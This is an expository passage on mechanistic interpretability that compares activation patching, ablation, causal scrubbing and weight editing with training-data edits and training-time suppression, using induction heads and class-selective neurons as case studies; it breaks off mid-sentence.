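# Editing the Training Environment as a Causal Test of Interpretability Claims

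## What an interpretability claim says and where it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by the computations inside them. Its results are usually claims about a part of a network, such as that a component copies names or detects negation. Researchers mostly test such a claim by altering the part in a trained network and observing the output. They can also change the training environment, train a new network, and check whether the part and the behaviour still appear. The two tests can give conflicting results without either being wrong, because one sentence about a component often combines several claims.

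### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training begins from random weights, which the seed determines. At each step, the training algorithm computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network did on some examples, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. For a language model, the loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes its activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, afresh for every input.

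In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, such as a maze or a computer terminal, and training makes actions that led to reward more probable. What the agent experiences depends partly on what it does, so there is no fixed set of training examples. An experimenter can choose the environment but not exactly what the agent experiences in it.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. Multi-layer perceptrons process each position separately. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can remove one head's contribution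 and leave the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that predicts and causally affects the expression of some concept. It defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and information flows along the edges.

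### Three places to intervene

Training experience shapes the weights, the weights and the current input determine the activations, and the activations lead to behaviour. With $D$ for the training experience, $s$ for the seed and $x$ for an input, the chain is

$$\theta = T(D, s), \qquad h = f_\theta(x), \qquad y = g_\theta(h).$$

Here $T$ is the whole training procedure, including the architecture and the loss; $\theta$ is the weights; $h$ is the activations at some layer; and $y$ is the output. The weights enter twice because the layers after $h$ also have weights.

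In causal inference, do(B) means setting B by hand, regardless of its usual causes. On a chain A → B → C, this deletes the arrow into B and leaves the arrow from B to C alone, as *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) works out formally. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a small network in the same way. Setting a neuron to zero replaces one of the network's equations, and patching replaces one internal value during a single run. The three links of the training chain give three interventions.

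| Intervention | What the experimenter sets | What stays fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(activations) | An internal value on a given input | All weights, the input, the training history | Later activations and the output on that input |
| do(weights) | Some weights of a finished model | The other weights, the training history | Activations and output on any input |
| do(data) | The data, environment or order of training | Architecture, loss, training algorithm and, where possible, the seed | Every weight, and so everything after it |

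A test-time intervention changes the activations or weights of a finished model without further training. Common examples are ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. In a training edit, the researcher changes the data, written do(data), trains a new model, and compares it with one trained on the unedited data. Training-time suppression falls between the two. The researcher keeps the data the same but suppresses a structure while the model learns, either through the loss or by fixing activations. In the notation above, this changes $T$ but not $D$.

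Ablating part of a network leaves the rest unchanged, so any change in output is due to the missing part. But the rest was trained alongside that part and may have come to rely on it. After a training edit, all the weights may differ, and the new network may have learned a substitute for the part. This makes the two networks harder to compare, but a training edit is also the only way to find out whether a substitute was available.

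In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability papers often describe correlations as causes. They sort questions by Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, and say that evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. The ladder does not separate ablation from retraining, which are both interventions but answer different questions because they set different variables.

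### Induction heads and how to measure them

Induction heads, the best-studied components in language models, make a good test case. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the sequence AB…A, it predicts B, which is likely to come next in ordinary writing.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A "previous-token" head in the earlier layer writes into each position a record of the token just before it, so B's position records that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head matches the current token against those records, attends to B and raises B's probability. The mechanism does not depend on which tokens A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once induction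 heads have formed, a model gets better at finishing a repeated "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues define the head by two properties on repeated random tokens, where knowledge of language is no help: prefix matching (attending to the token after the earlier copy) and copying (making that token more likely). The usual prefix-matching score, which Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write out, takes a random sequence $r_1 \dots r_s$ followed by its own first $s-1$ tokens and computes

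$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1},$$

where $A_{j,k}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to position $k$ from position $j$. For the sequence ABCAB, the score averages the attention from the second A to the first B and from the second B to C. A perfect head scores 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best heads in eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, against about 0.011 for a random head.

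Counting induction heads requires a cutoff, and there is no standard one. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts heads that score above 0.3, while Şahin and colleagues report those above 0.8. Prefix matching is also not enough by itself, because Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that attend to the right token but make it less likely.

In-context learning, the ability that induction heads supposedly explain, has two meanings. It can mean few-shot learning, where a user puts some worked examples in the prompt and the model carries on the task. Olsson and colleagues use a broader meaning: prediction improves as the context gets longer. Their in-context learning score compares the average loss at the 50th token with the average loss at the 500th. Taken as $L_{50} - L_{500}$, so that higher is better, it rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4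 while their models were reading roughly their 2.5 billionth to 5 billionth training token, and induction heads formed in the same window. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms; a gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability.)

After the jump, the score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters, even though few-shot ability grows with size. Şahin and colleagues suggest this is because the score mostly tracks copying. When they computed it only where copying could not supply the answer, the sudden jump in an ordinary model disappeared.

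### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "this head is an induction head and underlies in-context learning" combines different kinds of claim. In 1963, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished between the mechanism, development, function and evolution of an animal's behaviour, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies his questions to AI. For the head, four kinds of claim are worth separating.

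"This head is an induction head" is a content claim, meaning a claim about what a component represents or, for an agent, which cue or goal it follows. Here the claim is that the head works by matching an earlier occurrence of the current token rather than, say, by attending a fixed distance back. A high score on random tokens supports this only for random tokens. The same head may do more on real text, and Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-token test and also helped with translation.

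A use claim is the claim that a component contributes to a behaviour in a particular trained model, and ablation tests it directly. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model with its induction heads zeroed got much worse but stayed above chance. On few-shot tasks, however, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, a largely separate set whose output indicates which task the examples demonstrate. So the use claim about induction heads can hold for one meaning of in-context learning and be doubtful for the other.

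A learning claim is the stronger claim that a model cannot acquire the capability unless the structure forms. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. Ordinary one-layer transformers cannot build induction heads and never gain much in-context learning. When the researchers let each head blend a token's key (the label that attention matches against) with the previous token's key, one layer was enough to form an induction head, and the one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning score. Deeper models with the same change showed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads are enough to produce the jump, but it does not rule out other mechanisms for other kinds of in-context learning.

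Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but excluded from the loss every token that could be predicted from an earlier matching pair, 31.7% of the total. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and it had 1 head with an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. The main comparison used a single seed, though two further runs showed similar trends. The result counts against the claim that few-shot learning requires many induction heads to form suddenly, but less clearly against the claim that it requires any, since one strong head survived.

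Even for copying, the number of heads a model needs depends on what else in the model can copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes models with a dedicated copying component. These models repeat random sequences better than ordinary ones do, and they form 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15.

An origin claim says that a particular kind of training experience produced the structure or behaviour, for instance that repeated phrases in the training text produced an induction head. Testing it requires changing the training data, do(data), because interventions on the finished model cannot show what produced it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this by retraining small models to check which text builds induction heads. An origin claim can be right even when the matching learning claim is wrong. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added copying exercises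 to the training text and got more induction-head activity without consistent few-shot gains.

### Why one answer does not give the others

If a model fails when its induction heads are ablated, Barez and colleagues argue, this shows that the heads are necessary at that checkpoint, not that their formation caused the capability to develop. While the loss is high, training adjusts every weight that could lower it, so if the usual component is missing, another may develop that does the same work.

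The inference also fails in the other direction. A structure could be essential while a model learns but unused afterwards, in which case ablating it in the finished model would wrongly suggest that it never mattered. Yin and Steinhardt's work raises this possibility for induction heads, since some heads that start with high induction scores later become function-vector heads. The induction stage may be necessary for that change. Ablating the final model cannot test this, but suppression during training can at least provide evidence against it. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still formed, and still mattered for few-shot tasks, in their suppressed model.

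### The argument for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI has to study training, and that analysing finished models cannot replace it. In their view the scientific question is "why did the model develop this behavior?", not why it gave a particular output to a particular input. An account of the training process would apply to every model the process produces, whereas an account of one set of weights may not hold for a model trained with a different seed. They propose to measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the desired properties.

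Their most telling example from interpretability is neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of object. These neurons seemed ideal for explaining a network because it was easy to see what they represented. Later work found that they harmed performance, and still later work found that they were left over from early training. In the terms used above, the content claim looked correct but the use claim failed, and the training history was needed to explain why the neurons existed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise observes that interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms networks learn and has left open why they form.

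An obvious practical objection is that people are using these models now, harmful behaviour needs fixing now, and nobody can retrain a large model for every question about it. Barez and colleagues concede that controlled changes to training data are rare at realistic scale because of the cost. Joshi and colleagues also describe a school of "pragmatic interpretability" that works towards measurable proxies instead of explanations. Biderman and colleagues address this practical objection under the names "Safety Pragmatism" and "Engineering Sufficiency". They accept that quick fixes are often necessary and want the study of training to supplement them, but they hold that patching invites repeat failures. Their example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO". OpenAI responded by quietly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts,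 which left the underlying bias in place.

The practical reply is right about use claims. An engineer deciding whether to switch off a component in a deployed model needs to know what it does in that model, and a retrained model may do the job differently. The reply is much weaker for learning and origin claims. Someone planning the next model needs these claims, which concern training runs that did not happen. Biderman and colleagues make an origin claim when they call jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) a direct result of the patching habit. They cite earlier work on jailbreaks to support it, but by their own standard the claim still needs a retraining experiment, which their position paper does not provide.

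## Patching activations and ablating weights in a trained model

A test-time intervention can show whether a component contributes to a behaviour, but what the result means depends on what replaces the original activation and how the other components respond.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome". The researcher then runs the model three times.

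1. In the clean run, the model reads the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, say the output of one attention head, with the value saved from the clean run.

If the patched model leans towards "Paris", the head carries something that distinguishes the two monuments. The usual measure of this lean is a difference of logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. With $LD = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$, the normalised effect of the patch is

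$$E = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. Then $E = 3.5/7 = 0.5$, so the patch recovered half the difference between the corrupted and clean runs.

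Logit differences suit transformers because components add their outputs together, and a component that raises every city's logit equally drops out of the subtraction. Probabilities are harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also note that the logit difference can give a high score to a patch that only breaks the model. In the example above, a patch that leaves Paris and Rome with equal logits moves the difference from −3 to 0 and scores 0.43, almost as much as the genuine patch. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the damage.

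Patching can find only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences asking for a location, so a component that handles the language or the type of question will not show up. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the same sentence to find where the model stores the language. The choice of prompts limits which content claims a patch can support.

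### Necessity and sufficiency

The steps above copy a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Noising and denoising results do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the completion, but denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron's input still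 lacks "Peace".

The neuron can therefore be "sufficient" in the denoising test and still depend on the head to complete the phrase. Its clean activation already contains the result of the head's computation, and the last step of any calculation will pass the same test.

### Ablation and weight edits

Ablation tests much the same thing as noising, but it does not require a corrupted prompt matched to the clean one. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input, often a random one.

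A head may supply later layers with a roughly constant signal that they depend on, so zeroing the head can remove more than its information about the input. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the average of many activations may be a value that no real input produces. Resample ablation inserts a value that the component takes on a real input, though that value may be inconsistent with the rest of the prompt.

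Weight edits make a change permanent. Zeroing the matrix through which an attention head writes to the residual stream has the same effect as zero-ablating that head on every input. Other edits alter what a component does instead of removing it. For example, researchers edited an agent for the video game CoinRun by hand so that it would not detect certain hazards. ROME, a method for rewriting facts in language models, makes a small calculated change to one multi-layer perceptron matrix so that the model completes a factual prompt with a new answer.

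### Causal scrubbing

Patching one component at a time shows which components matter, but a researcher may still be wrong about what those components compute. Causal scrubbing tests an explicit hypothesis about the whole computation. Heimersheim and Nanda classify it as a confirmatory method, for use after exploratory patching has suggested a circuit.

The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph that specifies what each component computes and from which inputs. The procedure then replaces each component's activation with one from a different input on which, according to the hypothesis, the component would compute the same value. Components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

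Take the hypothesis that an induction head passes on only the identity of the token that followed the earlier match. Its output on one text where that token is "Dursley" should then be interchangeable with its output on any other text where the token is "Dursley". If the swap makes predictions worse, the head was carrying something else that the model used. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered,

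$$R = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers across inputs. If the intact model has a loss of 2, the shuffled one 6 and the scrubbed one 3, the hypothesis recovers 75%.

This is stricter than ordinary patching because the researcher must say in advance which differences between inputs should not matter, and the procedure then varies all of them at once. Passing the test still doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the score compares average losses, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A vague hypothesis also passes more easily than a specific one, because treating a large block of the network as a single step permits fewer swaps.

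### Ablating induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested the use claim about induction heads on few-shot tasks. They ranked the heads of two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

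Half of the tasks used invented patterns, so the model had to rely on the examples in the prompt. In one, it had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters (XHXH) and "Bar" otherwise. In another, pairs of words belonged together by category: a fruit with an animal, or a piece of furniture with a profession. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score about 50%.

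| Task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% of induction heads ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Removing about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads lowered performance on the letter task most of the way to chance. On the word task, ablating 1% of the heads lowered performance by only 3 points, but ablating 3% lowered it by 30. Perhaps the remaining induction heads compensated until they were removed too, or perhaps this task depends more on lower-ranked heads. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

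The effect carried over to ordinary language tasks, though less uniformly. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. Ablating the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B cut this improvement by 63.8% when the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film-review sentiment the cut was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. But on hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference from random ablation.

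Crosbie and Shutova tested the content claim in a second experiment. They blocked heads from attending to tokens that had directly followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, and left the rest of the heads' attention alone. Doing this to 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, not far above the 59.7% for removing the same heads entirely. So most of what these heads contributed to the task depended on the induction pattern. The researchers ran this version only on the invented tasks.

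These results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova compared induction heads only with random heads, so induction heads could matter far more than random heads but less than function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova also note that no targeted ablation can show whether other mechanisms contribute. Their experiment does not settle the learning claim, because both models had finished training.

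### Redundancy

Random controls protect against mistaking general damage for a specific effect. It is harder to avoid the opposite mistake of finding no effect and concluding that a component does nothing.

Suppose two units, $a$ and $b$, each equal 1 when some cue is present in the input and 0 when it is absent. A later layer adds them and caps the sum at 1:

$$y = \max(0,\, a+b) - \max(0,\, a+b-1).$$

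The output $y$ then tracks the cue. If the cue appears in half of all inputs, each unit has an average of 0.5, and the ablations give these outputs:

| Intervention | Output with the cue | Output without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set either unit to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Set both units to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set either unit to its mean | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set both units to their means | 1 | 1 |

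Zeroing either unit alone changes nothing, but zeroing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who zeroed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Mean ablation of both units stops the output from depending on the cue, but a researcher who checked only inputs that contain the cue would see no change.

Denoising works better here because copying either unit from a run with the cue into a run without it raises the output from 0 to 1, which shows that each unit is sufficient. For a circuit that needs both units at once, like the "Nobel Peace" example, noising finds the parts that denoising misses. Using both methods therefore helps, but larger groups remain a problem because Llama-3-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million triples, too many to ablate one by one.

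### Self-repair

In the example above, both units are active all the time. Language models also contain components that contribute more only when another component is ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance both by what its output added directly to the logit of the model's top answer and by how far that logit fell when they resample-ablated the layer.

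Ablating a layer should lower the top answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found a smaller drop. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than in the intact model. Some later multi-layer perceptrons, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in this study at about 70% of the lost contribution.

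Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads and ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE,$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is gone, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Over a million tokens of training text, many heads in the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B showed some self-repair. It was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.

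Some of the self-repair seen after ablating a head comes from normalization. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every remaining contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. The ablation then understates the head's effect even though no other component has taken on its function.

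A small ablation effect is weak evidence against the claim that a model uses a particular head, because the intact model may well have used the head even if the ablated model can do without it.

### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the subject of a prompt with a similar one and adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the noise produced a clear peak of importance for factual recall around layer 16, but the peak did not stand out when the subject was replaced. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

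Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". An attention head in the first layer normally detects the repeated name and helps the model answer correctly. Under noise, the head appeared to harm the answer, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. The noise seems to have broken the head, so patching was measuring a mechanism that no longer worked properly. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend replacing the subject instead of adding noise.

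A subtler version arises when researchers patch one direction within an activation and leave the rest alone, on the theory that a single direction encodes the feature they care about. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that such a patch can work through a dormant pathway, which the model does not use on normal inputs. A network with three hidden units is enough to see how. For an input $x$, let

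$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third unit does all the work. Nothing reads the first unit, and the second never varies, although the output would respond if it did. Now patch from an input $x'$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. This adds $(x'-x)/2$ to both $h_1$ and $h_2$ and leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The new output is

$$y = 2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'.$$

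The patch changes the answer completely by moving information from a unit that the rest of the network doesn't use into a normally inactive unit that affects the output. The result wrongly suggests that the network kept its information in the patched direction. If the first two units belong to one component, patching the whole component changes nothing, because $h_2$ is zero on both inputs. A larger effect from patching part of a component than from patching all of it is therefore a warning sign.

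Makelov and colleagues reported such directions in real models, both on the John and Mary task and in factual recall. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that researchers find intuitive and desirable, and that the reported cases were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The arithmetic above is not in doubt, but the two groups disagree about what should count as an illusion and how often one occurs in practice.

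### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where patching indicates the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they used denoising to measure how much of the answer each group of layers could restore. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time and checked whether edits worked better where the patching effect was larger.

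Edits were not more successful where patching had a larger effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between patching effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching result raised that to 94.8%.

ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there may have been little variation in success to predict. But they repeated the test with three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Edit success varied more in those tests, and the patching results still explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. The strongest positive relationship appeared when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt,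 as in the patching experiment.

Hase and colleagues conclude that patching and editing measure different things. Patching shows which layers carry a fact during a normal run, while a successful edit shows where a change can override the fact, which may be possible at many layers. Makelov and colleagues link the mismatch to their own result, since an edit may also act through a dormant pathway. Under either explanation, a successful edit at some layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

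### Circuits with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so nobody can check whether a method has found it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers with circuits chosen in advance. Most implement short programs. During training, the researchers swapped internal values between inputs and penalised the network unless each swap had the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the program. They also penalised any effect from swapping components outside the circuit.

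In tests on 16 models, methods based on patching did well. ACDC, which patches connections and discards those that make little difference, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand had not settled which method was better. A fast approximation to patching that uses gradients did poorly, though an improved version matched ACDC. With mean ablation, only components in the true circuit had an effect, but with zero ablation, some components outside it did too.

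This test probably favoured patching, since Gupta and colleagues had trained the models with the same kind of intervention. They also found that the models had unusually small gradients, which may have put the competing methods at a disadvantage. Each model also performs only one task. A method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on a large one, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will.

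In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a problem with faithfulness, the score researchers usually use to choose between circuits. Researchers compute it by replacing every signal outside a proposed circuit and comparing the output with the intact model's. Geng and colleagues took pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the circuit with the better score also agreed more often with the intact model's answers on new prompts.

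The tests covered ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in ordinary trained models. When four automated methods were used to find circuits for the four ordinary-model tasks, the score was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, even with resample ablation. Zero ablation was often much worse. In one set of altered circuits for completing a year with a later year, the share of wrong choices rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros. For altered circuits on the four tasks, the median loss from a wrong choice was 1 percentage point of agreement with resampling and 14 with zeros, so many of the resampling errors were between circuits of almost equal quality.

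Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the inputs the circuit receives once everything around it has changed. To test this, they took 100 wrong choices that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the choice and still did so on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence for their explanation, but they warn that a restored signal may give the circuit information it could not have computed. They also acknowledge a weakness in their standard for the better circuit, since a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

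These methods fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

### Advantages over retraining

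Despite these problems, test-time interventions take little compute. Patching every head of Llama-3-8B separately takes 1,024 extra runs for each pair of prompts and no training. Geng and colleagues ran 1,680 automated circuit searches, each limited to 30 minutes. By contrast, Şahin and colleagues had to train a model from scratch to suppress its induction heads.

The interventions also act on the same model that the use claim is about, so differences between seeds cannot explain the result.

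A researcher can target one component at one position in the text, or even one connection between components. Path patching, for example, changes what a single later component receives from an earlier one without changing the earlier component's effect on anything else. Changes to training data are much less precise. Removing repeated phrases from a corpus might stop an induction head from forming, but it would also change whatever else the model learns from those phrases.

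## Suppressing an internal structure while the model learns

Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020) that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn a component at all. Suppressing the component during training can provide evidence, because the network has all of training to find another way to do the task.

One way to suppress a structure is through the loss. If $S$ measures how much of the structure a network contains, training can minimise

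$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda S.$$

A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The larger $\lambda$ is in magnitude, the more task performance can drop for a given change in $S$. The other way to suppress a structure is clamping, which overwrites some activations with chosen values at every training step while the rest of the network adapts to them.

If a network does as well without the structure, the learning claim is wrong for that architecture, data and length of training, unless the network has kept the structure in a form that $S$ does not detect. If the network does worse, the claim gains support, but the penalty may have harmed another function of the same components.

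### Class-selective neurons

Many neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, such as a breed of dog. Ablation studies gave conflicting results about whether these neurons matter. Leavitt and Morcos write that removing selective neurons one at a time generally did little harm, while removing many together suggested that selectivity was useful. In another study, ablation lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy often barely changed.

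Leavitt and Morcos instead trained networks to be less selective. A unit in their networks is a filter that scans the whole image, and its activation is the average over the image. They defined its selectivity index as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 0.6 on its favourite class and 0.2 on the rest scores 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

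They then trained with the loss

$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The sum is the ordinary classification loss, in which $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's predicted probability for class $c$. The last term contains $\mu_{SI}$, the selectivity index averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos exempted the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each one represents a class.

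They trained networks from 20 random seeds at each setting. Without the penalty, ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, reached 51.57% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a standard image dataset, with a mean selectivity of 0.35. At $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Reducing selectivity below 0.10 lowered accuracy by increasing amounts. On CIFAR10, an easier dataset with ten classes, selectivity in the similar network ResNet20 could be cut 2.5-fold without reducing accuracy. A 20-fold cut, almost to zero, changed accuracy by only about 2%.

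Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at $\alpha = 5$ ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Extra loss terms sometimes improve accuracy on new images just by constraining the network, whatever they measure. Here, the same term helped or harmed accuracy depending on its sign, so the change in selectivity itself probably explains the gain from suppression.

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The CIFAR10 results support this well, but the Tiny ImageNet results support the narrower conclusion that the network learns more selectivity than it needs, since accuracy fell once very little selectivity remained.

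### Selectivity hidden in combinations of neurons

A network could satisfy the penalty without really giving up selectivity. Suppose unit $a$ responds only to cats and unit $b$ only to dogs, so that both score 1. The network could replace them with

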